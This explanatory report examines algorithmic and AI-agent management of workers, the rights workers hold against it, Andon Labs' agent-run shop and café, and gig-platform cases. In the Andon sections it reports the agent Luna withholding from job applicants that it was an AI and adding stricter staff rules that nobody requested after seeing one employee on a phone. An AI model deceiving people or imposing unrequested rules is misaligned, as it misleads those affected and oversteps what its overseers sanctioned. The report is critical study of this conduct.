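# AI agents as managers and the oversight rights of the people they manage

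## What is an AI manager, and which rights are in question?

An AI manager is an AI system that manages people by assigning their tasks, setting their hours or pay, or rating, warning, suspending or dismissing them. It is the newest part of algorithmic management, the use of software, with or without AI, to manage workers wholly or partly. Ride-hailing and food delivery relied on this practice to grow. Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions, notes that without it platforms could not match clients with workers quickly or supervise a large and scattered workforce. Warehouses, shops, banks and hospitals have since adopted parts of it, which raises the question of what workers can do when the software gets something wrong.

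In an ordinary case, a courier opens her delivery app and cannot log in. She gets a message that the company has suspended her account for breaking its terms, with no mention of a delivery, date or customer. The help page leads to a form, which triggers an automatic reply, and she can't find a phone number for anyone at the company. Platforms use the term "deactivation" for suspending or closing a worker's account, which stops the worker's work and income.

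This courier is invented, but real drivers have been in her position. In June 2026, several Chicago-area drivers who said Uber had wrongly removed them got their accounts back after asking a television station for help, according to ABC7 Chicago's *More Chicago-area rideshare drivers reinstated after investigation into deactivation complaints* (2026). This worked for those drivers, but it is a poor model for everyone else because a newsroom chooses which cases to take and has no duty to respond to anyone.

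### What the software does

Managing people means allocating work, evaluating it and disciplining those who fall short, and software now does some of each. Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* describes how algorithms on online platforms match projects to workers by skills, availability or bids, and often set a time limit for the task. These platforms evaluate workers mainly through client ratings. The plainest example of discipline is deactivating a worker's account, and a milder one is a program cancelling a worker's shifts because of a low performance score.

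In practice the three occur together. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) found that automatic rating of workers tends to go along with cancelled shifts and with tasks assigned according to customer ratings. So a courier whose score is falling may get fewer orders next week without a warning or a letter she could answer.

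The software also varies widely. The simplest kind applies a fixed rule, such as closing a worker's account if the average rating drops below a set number. A person wrote that rule, and anyone who knows it can check the outcome against it. Statistical scoring is harder to check. A model trained on past cases gives each worker a score, such as the likelihood that a claim for an undelivered order is fraudulent, and the system acts once the score crosses a threshold. The score combines many weighted factors, and the company's own staff may struggle to trace it.

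An AI agent is a language model given tools, memory and a goal, which takes a series of actions without a human choosing each one. It can also decide what counts as misconduct, which a person settles beforehand when a system applies a fixed rule and usually when it produces a score. For example, an agent can talk to an employee about lateness, write a lateness policy that evening and send a warning under it the next day. Since 2026 such agents have managed real staff, as in the shop that the company Andon Labs set up.

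Many algorithmic management tools contain no AI, according to the OECD brief *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* The EU's AI Act covers only those that use AI.

### Recommending and deciding

How much a system leaves for a person to decide matters at least as much as how sophisticated it is. *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (De Micheli, Dente and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, sorts systems on this basis. A dashboard that shows performance figures leaves the conclusions to the manager. A scheduling tool may propose shifts that take effect only once a manager approves them. More autonomous systems allocate tasks or judge job applications with little or no human intervention, and the study puts AI agents in this group. It concludes that most of the systems companies now use advise or propose.

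That is only partly reassuring, because a supervisor can approve a decision with a single click. A supervisor who receives two hundred proposed warnings in a shift and approves every one has decided very little, whatever their formal role. Even so, having a human involved can matter legally. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, regulates solely automated decisions, meaning decisions about a person in which no human plays a real part. A company therefore has a reason to place a human somewhere in the process. Meaningful human control requires that this person can understand the decision, change it and answer for it. Whether they can depends on the workplace, and nobody can determine it by examining the software.

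### The rights, from weakest to strongest

Suppose the courier wants her account back. These are the rights that could help her, in rough order of strength:

1. Notice. The company must tell her that software monitors her, rates her or makes decisions about her. She learns that a machine may have suspended her, and no more.
2. Explanation. The company must give reasons for this particular decision: which delivery, which rule, which data.
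3. Human review. A person with power to change the decision takes a fresh look at it.
4. Contestation with suspensive effect. Contestation is the worker's act of challenging a decision, with reasons and evidence, before someone who must answer. Suspensive effect means that the decision does not take effect until that challenge has an outcome, so she keeps working in the meantime.
5. Consultation of representatives. Before the company brings in or changes the system, it must hear the people who represent its workers. It need not do what they say.
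6. Co-determination. A works council, a body elected by a firm's employees with legal rights to information, consultation and, on some matters, consent, can block the system until the two sides agree or arbitration settles the matter.

Human review protects workers less when it lacks suspensive effect, because the decision stays in force until the review ends. A worker who is cleared after three weeks has still lost three weeks' income, and one who cannot afford to wait may drop a good case. But a platform that suspects a driver of assault has good reason to stop the driver working at once. Suspensive effect would therefore need exceptions, and the protection it gave workers would depend heavily on how broad those exceptions were.

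Ranking consultation above the individual rights is also open to dispute. It ranks higher because it addresses the rule itself, for everyone, before the rule has hurt anybody. But a courier who cannot log in today is helped less by a duty to listen to her representatives than by a reviewer who answers the phone.

Many workers say they don't receive even notice, the weakest of the six rights. Fewer than half say their employer informed them about its use of digital technologies, and only 18% recall a detailed explanation that covered drawbacks and their rights, according to the European Parliament's December 2025 resolution, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*. More than half of employers and managers, however, say they did inform their staff.

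A different obstacle to explanation is that managers may not have one to give. In an OECD survey of more than 6,000 managers in six countries, 27% of those whose firms use such tools reported trouble following the logic of the tools' decisions or recommendations, and 28% said it was unclear who is accountable when a decision turns out wrong. De Micheli and colleagues found that EU law gives detailed rights to explanation and human review only to platform workers, under the Platform Work Directive of 2024.

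Some employers offer a way to object whether or not the law requires one. Eurofound's *A new world of work*, which gives first results from the agency's 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, finds that 26% of workers say a computer program decides some elements of their work. Just over half of these workers say there is a clear procedure for raising a disagreement.

De Micheli and colleagues used the same survey to test whether such a procedure helps. They compared workers under algorithmic management with otherwise similar workers in the same country, sector and occupation. Stress was 6.2 percentage points more common among the algorithmically managed, and the ability to take an hour off when needed was 6.3 points less common. Where the employer had a formal procedure to contest or review decisions, the gap in getting an hour off disappeared, but the procedure made no clear difference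 to stress, rest between workdays or work–life balance. Data from a single year cannot establish cause, and a procedure can exist without anyone using it. Still, the result is consistent with the view that complaint channels may get workers the small, concrete things they can ask for without changing the pace and pressure of the job.

The collective rights depend on workers having representatives whom the employer can consult. Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024* found that 53% of EU employees have a trade union, works council or similar body where they work. The share is about 85% in workplaces with over 250 employees and 25% in those with fewer than ten. In the OECD survey, 63% of firms say they consult workers, but the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD (TUAC) objects in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that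 these consultations mainly reach managers.

### Oversight by the employer is something else

Human oversight is the employer's or platform's duty to have people watch how a system works and step in. It is often mentioned alongside workers' rights, and the two are easy to confuse. The European Parliament's resolution asks the Commission to propose a law with both. According to ITPro's *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of ‘algorithmic management’ systems*, humans would oversee all decisions that such systems take or support, and a human would always take the decisions on hiring, dismissal, pay changes and discipline. These would be the employer's obligations, while workers could request an explanation and ask for a review. Parliament adopted the resolution by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions, but it only requests legislation and does not yet give anyone these rights.

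An overseer works for the platform and chooses what to review. She might track the error rate across ten thousand suspensions and correctly find that it is low, while the courier stays locked out by mistake. By contrast, a right held by the courier takes effect when the courier invokes it, concerns that courier's case, and obliges somebody to respond.

Oversight has the advantage of not depending on anyone to complain. In Eurofound's survey, 25% of women and 21% of men said they would be afraid to ask for better working conditions if they wanted them. Some of those people will never use an individual right, however well it is drafted. That is a good reason to have oversight as well as individual rights, and perhaps a better reason to have representatives who can complain on a worker's behalf, but oversight is still not a power held by the people under the system.

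### How many people work under such systems

Estimates of how common algorithmic management is vary widely. De Micheli and colleagues point out that, for Germany, one 2024 survey of companies gives 16.5% and another gives 78%. They conclude that the available surveys cannot provide a clear benchmark.

The higher German figure comes from the OECD survey, which Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu analyse in full in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). Newspapers most often quote an EU figure of 42%, which De Micheli and colleagues calculated themselves from the European Working Conditions Survey. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) uses the same interviews but reports much lower figures. The Joint Research Centre separately surveyed 70,316 people, as its researchers explain in Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*.

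| Source | Who answered | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milanez and colleagues | Mid-level managers at firms with 20 or more employees in six countries | At least one of 15 kinds of software that instruct, monitor or evaluate workers | 90% of firms in the United States; 79% on average in France, Germany, Italy and Spain; 40% in Japan |
| De Micheli and colleagues | Workers in the EU | A computer program monitors performance, allocates tasks or determines working time; one is enough | 42.3% of workers |
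| Eurofound | Employees in the EU, from the same survey | The same three functions, each on its own | 19% monitored, 18% given tasks, 10% given hours |
| Joint Research Centre | Workers in the EU | Automatic allocation of shifts or of tasks, with monitoring as a separate category | 24% given shifts, 21% given tasks |

The OECD counts a firm as a user even if its only tool is software that tracks working time. Its definition also includes tools that collect data about workers without processing it. The OECD itself attributes its high totals to this broad definition. A firm that adopts a tool also may not apply it to everyone who works there.

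The 42% very likely includes people whom the software affects only slightly. In its published percentages, Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026) includes only workers who said that a program performs the function in question "to a large extent" or "to some extent". On that basis, the shares for all workers are 17% for monitoring, 16% for tasks and 10% for hours. These could add up to 42% only if almost nobody were subject to two of the functions at once, which is hard to believe. The 26% who say that a program decides some elements of their work looks like the better guide to the share of workers whose job a program directs to a noticeable degree.

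None of these totals measures how often software punishes workers. The closest figure comes from the OECD, which found that 14% of firms across the six countries use software to sanction poor performance and 23% use it to reward good performance.

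## What have AI agents done when put in charge of staff?

The tools in those surveys mostly apply standards that a manager has set. At a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, AI agents have both set and applied the standards, and the shop's agent recommended dismissing a worker under a policy it had written. Both businesses belong to Andon Labs, an AI research company that puts agents in charge of real businesses and observes the results. Much of the public evidence on AI agents managing employees comes from these two businesses, where only a handful of people work.

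### The shop and the café

Andon Labs took a three-year lease in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood, gave its agent, Luna, a corporate card, internet access and $100,000, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna picked the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Andon Market opened in April 2026, selling books, candles, prints and games. Luna runs it through security cameras, email, a phone line and the card, and customers order by talking to it on a wired telephone. It can't walk the shop floor, so it relies on the cameras, messages, records and what people choose to tell it.

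*On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market post in Luna's voice, describes Luna making dozens of decisions a day, including staff schedules, most of them without human input. Luna refers broken tools and strategic doubts to what the post calls the Board. However, an agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, and the one dismissal so far involved a good deal of human input.

Andon Labs, not Luna, is the staff's legal employer and provides guaranteed pay, fair wages and full legal protections, Fortune (2026) reports. When the lab launched the shop, it wrote that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," but added that this was the case "for now."

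An AI agent called Mona runs a café in Stockholm that opened in mid-April. Mona handles nearly everything except making and serving the coffee, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. A woman from Andon Labs lives nearby and looks after the cash register and the technical side. She rarely comes in, because the experiment is meant for Mona to manage without her.

Neither business has made money. Mona began with 300,000 kronor (about $28,000) and had 18,486 left less than three months later, according to Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). The San Francisco shop's bank balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months, according to 凤凰网's *全球首例* (2026), a Chinese summary of TIME magazine's reporting. Some of that money presumably paid for fitting out and stocking the shop. Lukas Petersson, the lab's chief executive, thinks lenient management and poor business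 judgement may both have contributed to the decline. SFist (2026) reported in the shop's opening month that he and his co-founder, Axel Backlund, never expected it to be lucrative.

### Hiring, with and without disclosure

Luna advertised the jobs on the recruitment site Indeed and interviewed candidates by phone. The Next Web reports that Luna offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes, and did not always disclose that it was an AI unless asked. Luna explained that being AI-operated is "not something I'd lead with in a job listing" because it would confuse candidates and put good ones off. A summary of the lab's launch post, daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, also reports that Luna withheld this fact when it judged that disclosure would hurt its chances of hiring.

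Customers were told more clearly than applicants that an AI ran the shop. A welcome sign there reads "First AI run store!!!", according to Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’*, so Luna had no general policy of hiding that it was an AI. It treated disclosure to applicants as a recruitment decision, and put filling the post ahead of their interest in knowing who their boss would be.

Mona, by contrast, disclosed in the first line of its LinkedIn advertisement that an AI was doing the hiring. About 30 people applied, and Mona passed over candidates with doctorates to hire Kajetan Grzelczak, who had made coffee for four years, after a 30-minute voice interview. According to the Oman Observer, Grzelczak first thought the advertisement was a joke because it appeared on 1 April.

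The two agents ran on different companies' models and in different countries. Either fact might explain the difference, but applicants could see neither. The agents otherwise showed fairly ordinary judgement as recruiters. Luna, for example, cited their lack of retail experience when it turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity.

### Rules, rotas and messages at night

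Luna can look at still images from a camera in the shop. Claw Times, relaying NBC News, reports that after Luna saw an employee using a phone during a slow hour, it rewrote the employee handbook with stricter rules on phone use. "We saw that, and thought, wow, it feels dystopian," Petersson said. The remark suggests the lab noticed the change after Luna made it.

Luna could both watch the staff and write their rules, and after seeing one person with a phone in a quiet hour, it made a rule for everybody. Many human managers also dislike phones on the shop floor, but they usually speak to the person holding one. Changing the handbook is a separate, slower job, and often someone else's. The person Luna saw may have had a good reason, which a still image would not show. SUCCESS quotes Oliver Kayas, a lecturer at Liverpool Business School who studies workplace surveillance, on older systems that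 proposed disciplining people for missed targets without data on circumstances such as a bereavement. Unlike a scoring model, an agent can ask for an explanation, but it decides whether to do so.

Most day-to-day failures were less sinister. Luna lost the staff rota the day after the opening and emailed every employee to ask if someone could come in. Mona booked an event for 150 people and failed to tell the staff. It also arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday without working out that the driver had no key, door code or place to leave the boxes.

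Grzelczak told reporters in the café's first week that the pay was good but that Mona ignored his right to disconnect from work. It messaged him at all hours of the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for purchases himself. Hanna Petersson of the lab's technical staff replied that examining such issues was part of the experiment, but said that if Mona had not offered a good salary, "we would have stepped in". The lab therefore guaranteed a minimum on wages, but treated the holiday requests and night messages, which were part of Grzelczak's working conditions, as things to observe.

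Fortune also reports, citing Petersson, that the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour protection authorities, which are among the strictest in Europe. This is some evidence that an AI manager can run a lawful workplace. It is weaker evidence about the complaints above, because an inspector visiting the premises would find little trace of a forgotten holiday request.

The baristas corrected Mona on some things. In its first week of ordering, Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes these examples from the lab's own post, along with the "Hall of Shame", a shelf where the baristas display Mona's odder purchases to customers. Grzelczak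 told Nextgov that Mona usually sides with the staff on small things. When he asked for a proper sandwich fridge, he got a cheaper cold plate. Mona stopped having sandwiches made in advance after he explained that they went bad before anyone bought them.

In each of these successful objections, the worker knew a physical fact that Mona did not have, and the correction was also good for the business. The gains were small and concrete, as they were with the complaint procedures in the European survey. These cases show little about how an agent would respond to an objection that cost it money, though the fridge case comes closest to testing this.

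Staff who object also need someone to receive the objection. In June two doctors from a Boston hospital, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy something at Andon Market while Luna was offline. The employee on duty was not authorised to accept cash, a card or a payment app. The purchase then took about two weeks of email, with failed payment links, contradictory instructions and some messages that Luna never answered. The customers lost only time, but a worker with a question about the next day's shift would have had no answer either.

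Andon Labs also switched the model running Mona from Google's Gemini to OpenAI's GPT 5.5 to compare how the two would manage the café. Grzelczak noticed a difference. The earlier Mona was flexible, didn't hurry to answer and didn't push. The later one checks stock down to the box, and asks why a table ordered no cinnamon buns and whether anyone tried to sell them some. He attributes the change to the new model, which is plausible, but the café was also running out of money by then, which might have made any manager stricter. If he is right, an employer can make an AI manager stricter overnight by switching its model, without changing any written rules.

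### The first dismissal, step by step

In July 2026 Luna fired one of its employees. Andon Labs announced the dismissal on 14 August, saying it was the first by an AI boss to its knowledge. TIME reported it the same day in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026).

The AI agent Luna wrote a staff handbook six days before it hired anyone, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a report by the technology publication The Decoder. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness after that could lead to dismissal. Luna then lost track of the handbook. A language model works from the text in its current input, so a document that is no longer there has no effect until something prompts the agent to search for it. Andon Labs regards this as typical of current agents, which follow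 direct instructions well but are poor at retaining knowledge over long periods and at acting unprompted.

One employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. The same employee had also bought snacks on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission. Other staff recalled Luna telling them not to worry too much about lateness.

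This changed only after someone at Andon Labs asked Luna to run "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and then to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit", as quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). The first request was neutral, but the second was leading, since people rarely ask that about an employee they want to keep.

Even so, Luna first recommended a more formal round of warnings, with a meeting and a written notice, which was close to what the handbook prescribed. Members of the lab's team then told Luna that they had already spoken formally with the employee several times, in person, without success. After hearing this, Luna recommended dismissal. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Luna also advised delivering the news in a conversation, which meant a human had to do it. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

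The lab called the dismissal "admittedly one where we had to remind her to act", but headlines about a machine firing a human mostly leave out the part people played. People chose when to raise the matter, framed the question and supplied the fact that turned a warning into a dismissal. Luna contributed the policy and the judgement in between, but could not check that fact because the conversations had happened offline.

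The human sign-off offers limited reassurance, because the people who reviewed the recommendation worked for the lab that had steered Luna towards it and were poorly placed to notice that the steering had gone too far. Petersson said the lab would have stepped in over an illegal or unethical decision, and that this was neither because the policy had been clearly stated. Whether the law would treat such a decision as a human one is a separate question, with its own case law.

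The employee could have disputed that. The handbook penalised *unexcused* lateness, and Luna had been excusing it for months. Employees often object when a manager waives a rule in practice and then enforces it all at once. Still, 17 late arrivals in 23 shifts is a poor record under almost any policy, and a customer waiting outside a locked shop for 68 minutes would be inconvenienced whether or not the lateness was excused. The outcome may well have been fair. But neither The Star nor The Next Web mentions the employee having a chance to see the record and answer it, which is when these arguments would have come up.

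### Where the accounts conflict

Andon Labs said the dismissal was consistent with store policy, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. That depends on whether the employee had first received a formal warning, and the published accounts disagree. The Next Web reports that Luna had issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training over several months, without taking any contractual action. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Manager Wrote the Rule*, writes that Luna let the lateness continue without issuing any warning. The passages of the lab's post quoted in The Star do not resolve the disagreement.

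The two versions may describe different things. Luna could have sent friendly reminders while lab staff held the serious conversations in person, and nobody issued the written warning that the handbook required. Luna's first recommendation was to start formal warnings, which it would have had little reason to propose if it had already worked through them. This doesn't prove that no warning was issued, because Luna had lost its own handbook and could have lost its record of past warnings too. In an ordinary dismissal dispute, the employee would settle the question by asking to see the warning letter.

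The accounts also differ on which Anthropic model Luna ran on. The Star and TechFeed report that it was Claude Opus 4.8, while The Next Web reports Claude Sonnet 4.6. SFist had named Sonnet 4.6 in April, so the lab most likely upgraded Luna between the opening and the dismissal, as it did with Mona. If so, the model that told staff not to worry about lateness may not have been the one that recommended dismissing someone for it.

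### What the staff made of it

The remaining staff disagree about working for Luna. One part-time employee, who had been there from the start, told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and that his supervisor was "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal had not unsettled him. He said his former colleague had been unreliable and strange to work with, and he was more worried that Luna couldn't run the shop at a profit.

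Ynetnews reports that other workers judged having an AI manager more harshly, calling it "nauseating and disgusting". A Ukrainian summary of the TIME article, InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект вперше звільнив людину* (2026), may give a fuller version of the same complaint. The worker finds the arrangement sickening but needs a job, and thinks that an industry with enough money to do anything should not do things just because it can.

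The two workers' views are compatible, because the first is describing the workload and the second is objecting to the principle. A person can find a lenient AI boss pleasant to work for and still be offended by the idea of having one. Luna had hired only three people before the dismissal, so these views don't show how common either opinion is. The second worker's remark about needing the job is still relevant to consent, because taking a job under an AI manager does not show that a person has accepted being managed by one.

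### Replaying the case on other models

Andon Labs replayed the scenario with other leading AI models and reported that the most advanced ones would have made the same decision as Luna, while weaker ones were more hesitant. Petersson said developers are increasingly training models "to be more ruthless and follow goals", and warned that letting such models fire people might produce a future that humans don't want to live in.

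He has also said that the experiment did not show an AI boss to be more ruthless or worse for the employee, and that a human boss would probably have fired this person much sooner. Both statements can be true if one is about today's agents and the other about their successors. But the replay supports the warning only weakly. A stronger model might recommend dismissal because it reads a long attendance record accurately and applies the written rule, which is what most people want from a manager, or because it is better at detecting what the person asking would like to hear. A single case with a leading question isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

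The lab could test what changes the recommendation by putting the question neutrally, leaving out the claim about earlier conversations, or adding a statement from the employee explaining the lateness. Adding the statement would be the most useful to workers, because it would show whether an agent gives an employee's explanation any weight once its operator has hinted at the answer.

Operators' hints may matter. Andon Labs had earlier worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, in which an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. Staff talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. A second phase with a better model and better tools largely ended the weeks of losses, but The Next Web reports that Anthropic still found the agent worryingly naive about contracts, security threats and impostors. People who can talk an agent into a bad sale might also be able to talk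 it into or out of dismissing someone. Employees might find this useful, but their employer writes the agent's instructions and can replace its model.

### From a research shop to ordinary employers

Andon Labs opened the shop to find failures before other companies run into them. Its founders told the Observer, in *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), that they believe this future is coming regardless and would rather run it first "while monitoring every interaction". A single shop is enough for that purpose. One rewritten handbook shows that an agent with a camera and editing rights will sometimes turn what it sees into a rule. An agent may also keep quiet about being an AI when disclosure is inconvenient, as one set of job interviews showed.

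There has been one dismissal, which is too few to show how often agents do such things. No human manager ran a similar shop for comparison, so Petersson's view that a human would have acted sooner is a guess, though a reasonable one. Andon Labs also has an interest in the story, because its business is testing what agents can be trusted with, and a first firing by an AI gets attention that an ordinary staffing decision would not.

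The conditions at Andon Market also favour the staff in ways that few employers would copy. The lab guarantees their pay, reads the agent's logs and can afford to lose money. A retail chain would more likely install an AI manager to save on supervisors, and would then have fewer people reading the logs. In San Francisco the forgotten handbook worked in the employee's favour for months, until someone from the lab noticed. The same kind of error could hurt an employee, for example if an agent lost track of an approved holiday and recorded the absence as misconduct. If nobody was reading the logs, the employee would have to find the mistake.

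Investors are already funding commercial versions. Skan AI has raised $63 million to watch how office staff work and build agents that copy them, according to The Next Web. Petersson expects AI to run whole companies and employ people, but he told Fortune that the larger disruption would come from AI-first firms with no human staff, which would undercut existing companies. If he is correct, rights against an AI manager would not help people whose employers lost business to those firms.

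Agents have also begun to take actions that affect people who never agreed to deal with them. The Next Web mentions one that removed a person from an Australian gym's waiting list because the booking software allowed it to. Luna could not complete a dismissal on its own, because Andon Labs had reserved that step for people. Another employer could connect its agent to the payroll and scheduling systems, and the agent could then end someone's shifts as easily as it places an order.

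## How has management by app treated gig workers?

Ride-hailing and delivery apps have managed drivers and couriers for over a decade, whereas Andon Labs' agents have managed a handful of people for a few months. *Algorithms of Exploitation*, published by the campaign group Human Rights Watch in May 2026, cites a World Bank estimate that as many as 435 million people now earn money through labour platforms of some kind. These apps mostly run on scores and formulas rather than agents that write their own rules, but their record is long enough to show what tends to go wrong. One recurring fault is that the software records a refused job, a missed shift or a late finish, but often not the reason for it.

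### Who gets the work

Many platforms use a worker's history, as well as their distance from a job, to decide whether to offer it to them. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025), which covers seven companies in the United States, identifies three factors that influence these offers: the jobs a worker has accepted in the past, customer ratings, and the worker's tier in a rewards programme.

Ratings have the most direct effect at Shipt, a grocery delivery company that averages a shopper's 50 latest ratings and offers the most lucrative orders to the shoppers with the highest scores. Elizabeth S., a shopper in Michigan, told Human Rights Watch that after two ratings of four stars out of five, she earned less than $150 on a Sunday, when she usually earned $200. If her other 48 ratings were perfect, those two would have lowered her average only to 4.96. Shipt says it ignores each shopper's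 lowest rating, which would raise her average to 4.98. But if most shoppers in a town have near-perfect scores, losing a few hundredths of a point can put someone behind nearly all of them in the ranking for the best orders.

One slow Sunday may have other causes, but other shoppers described the same drop. Isabel H. in Houston got a one-star rating because the store was out of many items on the customer's list, and she said it took her two weeks to recover financially.

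The effect of refusing work is harder to see. Uber's privacy notice lists a driver's likelihood of accepting a trip, based on past behaviour, among the factors used to match drivers with riders. Brahim Ben Ali, who drove for Uber in France until 2019, claims in Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’* that drivers who rejected too many rides got fewer offers or lost access to the app. Fewer offers need not be a deliberate punishment. A system that sends trips to the drivers most likely to accept them will send fewer to anyone who often says no, and the driver cannot tell this apart from a penalty.

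In a programme it was testing in several US locations, DoorDash published the thresholds couriers had to meet to get priority for the best-paying deliveries. They had to accept at least 70% of offers, complete 95% of orders, keep a rating of 4.7 and make 100 deliveries in 30 days. Couriers can plan around published thresholds, but turning down badly paid orders can make them lose priority for well-paid ones.

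Attendance can also affect a worker's ranking, and a court has intervened in one such case. Until early November 2020, Deliveroo riders in Italy booked their work sessions at the start of the week. The booking system opened to them at 11:00, 15:00 or 17:00, depending on their rank, according to Fava (2021), *L’ordinanza del Tribunale di Bologna in merito alla possibile discriminatorietà dell’algoritmo*. The rank came from two scores, one for reliability and one for taking part in peak periods. IREL's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* reports that riders at the top had priority, which left those at the bottom little chance of booking anything. A rider who failed to cancel a session at least 24 hours ahead began to lose rank, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's case summary, *Italy*.

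Suppose a rider wakes up with a fever two hours before a Friday session. It is too late to cancel without a penalty, so the rider's reliability score falls. When the rider next books, others have already taken the good sessions. These probably include the peak ones, and missing those could lower the second score too. The same would happen to a rider who joined a strike at short notice.

Fassina (2021), who heads the legal office of the Italian union confederation CGIL, writes in *L'algoritmo Franck, cieco ma non troppo* that three CGIL unions challenged Deliveroo's booking system in December 2019 as indirect discrimination, in which a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage. On 31 December 2020 the Court of Bologna agreed, finding the system unlawful because it did not separate legally protected reasons for absence, such as illness or a strike, from other reasons.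 Purificato's *Behind the Scenes of Deliveroo's Algorithm* describes the order as declaring the system *potentially* discriminatory, so the rule itself was at fault, regardless of its effect on any individual rider.

The ruling established a principle but did little for the riders already affected, because Deliveroo had stopped using the system about two months earlier and riders could not recover sessions they had lost in 2019. The ranking had only two named inputs, so the unions could see what it left out, but workers under newer systems may not be able to do the same. To excuse strikers and sick riders, Deliveroo would have had to record who was on strike and who was ill, which many riders would rather their platform didn't know. Leaving absences out of the ranking altogether would avoid that, but it would also leave more sessions without riders.

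### What the work pays

For years, Uber drivers in Britain could calculate their own pay. The fare depended on the trip's distance and duration, and Uber kept a fixed share, 20% at first and later 25%. In 2023 Uber introduced dynamic pricing, in which software sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. The software uses the location, the time, the probability that someone will cancel, and other factors that Uber does not disclose. Drivers see an offer but not the passenger's fare, and Uber forbids them to ask passengers about it.

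*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford study of the change, analysed more than 1.5 million trips that 258 British Uber drivers made between 2016 and 2024. The researchers got the records through the drivers' right under data protection law to a copy of their own data, a right that belongs beside notice and explanation. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, made the requests on the drivers' behalf. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver, which took specialists to decipher. One driver would have learned little about the system from those files, but pooling them showed what happened to pay across the group.

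Uber drivers' average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, fell 14%, from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after. These figures count all the time a driver is logged in and ready to work, which is how a British employment tribunal defined working time. Uber counts only the time spent driving to a pickup or carrying a passenger, and on that basis pay fell 3%, from £37.01 to £35.91. Neither measure deducts fuel, insurance or other costs.

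The gap between 14% and 3% shows that most of the loss came from drivers spending a smaller part of the day busy, since they earned almost as much per busy hour as before. Drivers wait longer when a platform takes on more of them than it has passengers for, and drivers told the researchers that this was happening. An oversupply would lower hourly earnings even under the old fixed fares. Binns and colleagues say that their design cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay.

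The researchers' evidence on Uber's share of the fare is stronger. The mean stayed at 25%, but the median rose to 29%. Uber took over half of the fare on some trips and lost money on others. Its share tended to be larger on expensive trips, so the mean understates its share of total fares. For example, if Uber kept 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its mean share would be 25%, but it would have kept £17 of the £50, or 34%. The researchers calculate that what Uber kept per driver for each hour on a trip, before its other costs, rose by 38% between 2020–22 and 2023–24. Prices in general also rose over those years, but by less.

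In the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, Uber said that it did not recognise the figures and that some of the claims were "totally false". It said that drivers see their potential earnings before they accept a trip, and that its percentage, averaged over a week, had been stable for several years. The Oxford data support the last point for the mean, but most drivers can do worse even when the average is stable. Of the 114 drivers with records from a year before the change to a year after, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

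The finding on predictability is less certain. Binns and colleagues trained models on one year's trips and tested how well they predicted pay in another year. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score below 0 is worse than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 for 2023. They interpret this as a sign that what drivers had learned about which trips pay well no longer applied. But models trained on 2017 and on 2019 both scored 0.83 for 2024, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting change. The score of −54 may reflect something odd in the 2022 data; Uber also changed what one of its fare fields recorded that year. A model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 for 2024, so drivers could probably learn the new pattern in time.

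The drivers were volunteers who had signed up with an organisation that campaigns against Uber's practices, and they were a tiny fraction of the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK. People with a grievance are more likely to sign up, but the trip records came from Uber's own systems, so aggrieved drivers could not have altered them.

In September 2026 a related group, Worker Info Exchange International, filed a collective action in Amsterdam for drivers in seven countries, according to *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026). The group argues that Uber breaches Article 22 of the GDPR by automating decisions about pay and the allocation of work. In estimates commissioned by the claimants, the economics consultancy Oxera put the average loss for affected drivers at £5,300 a year in the UK since 2021 and €7,500 a year in the Netherlands since 2022. The UK estimate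 starts two years before the change that the Oxford team studied, so the two sets of figures do not confirm each other.

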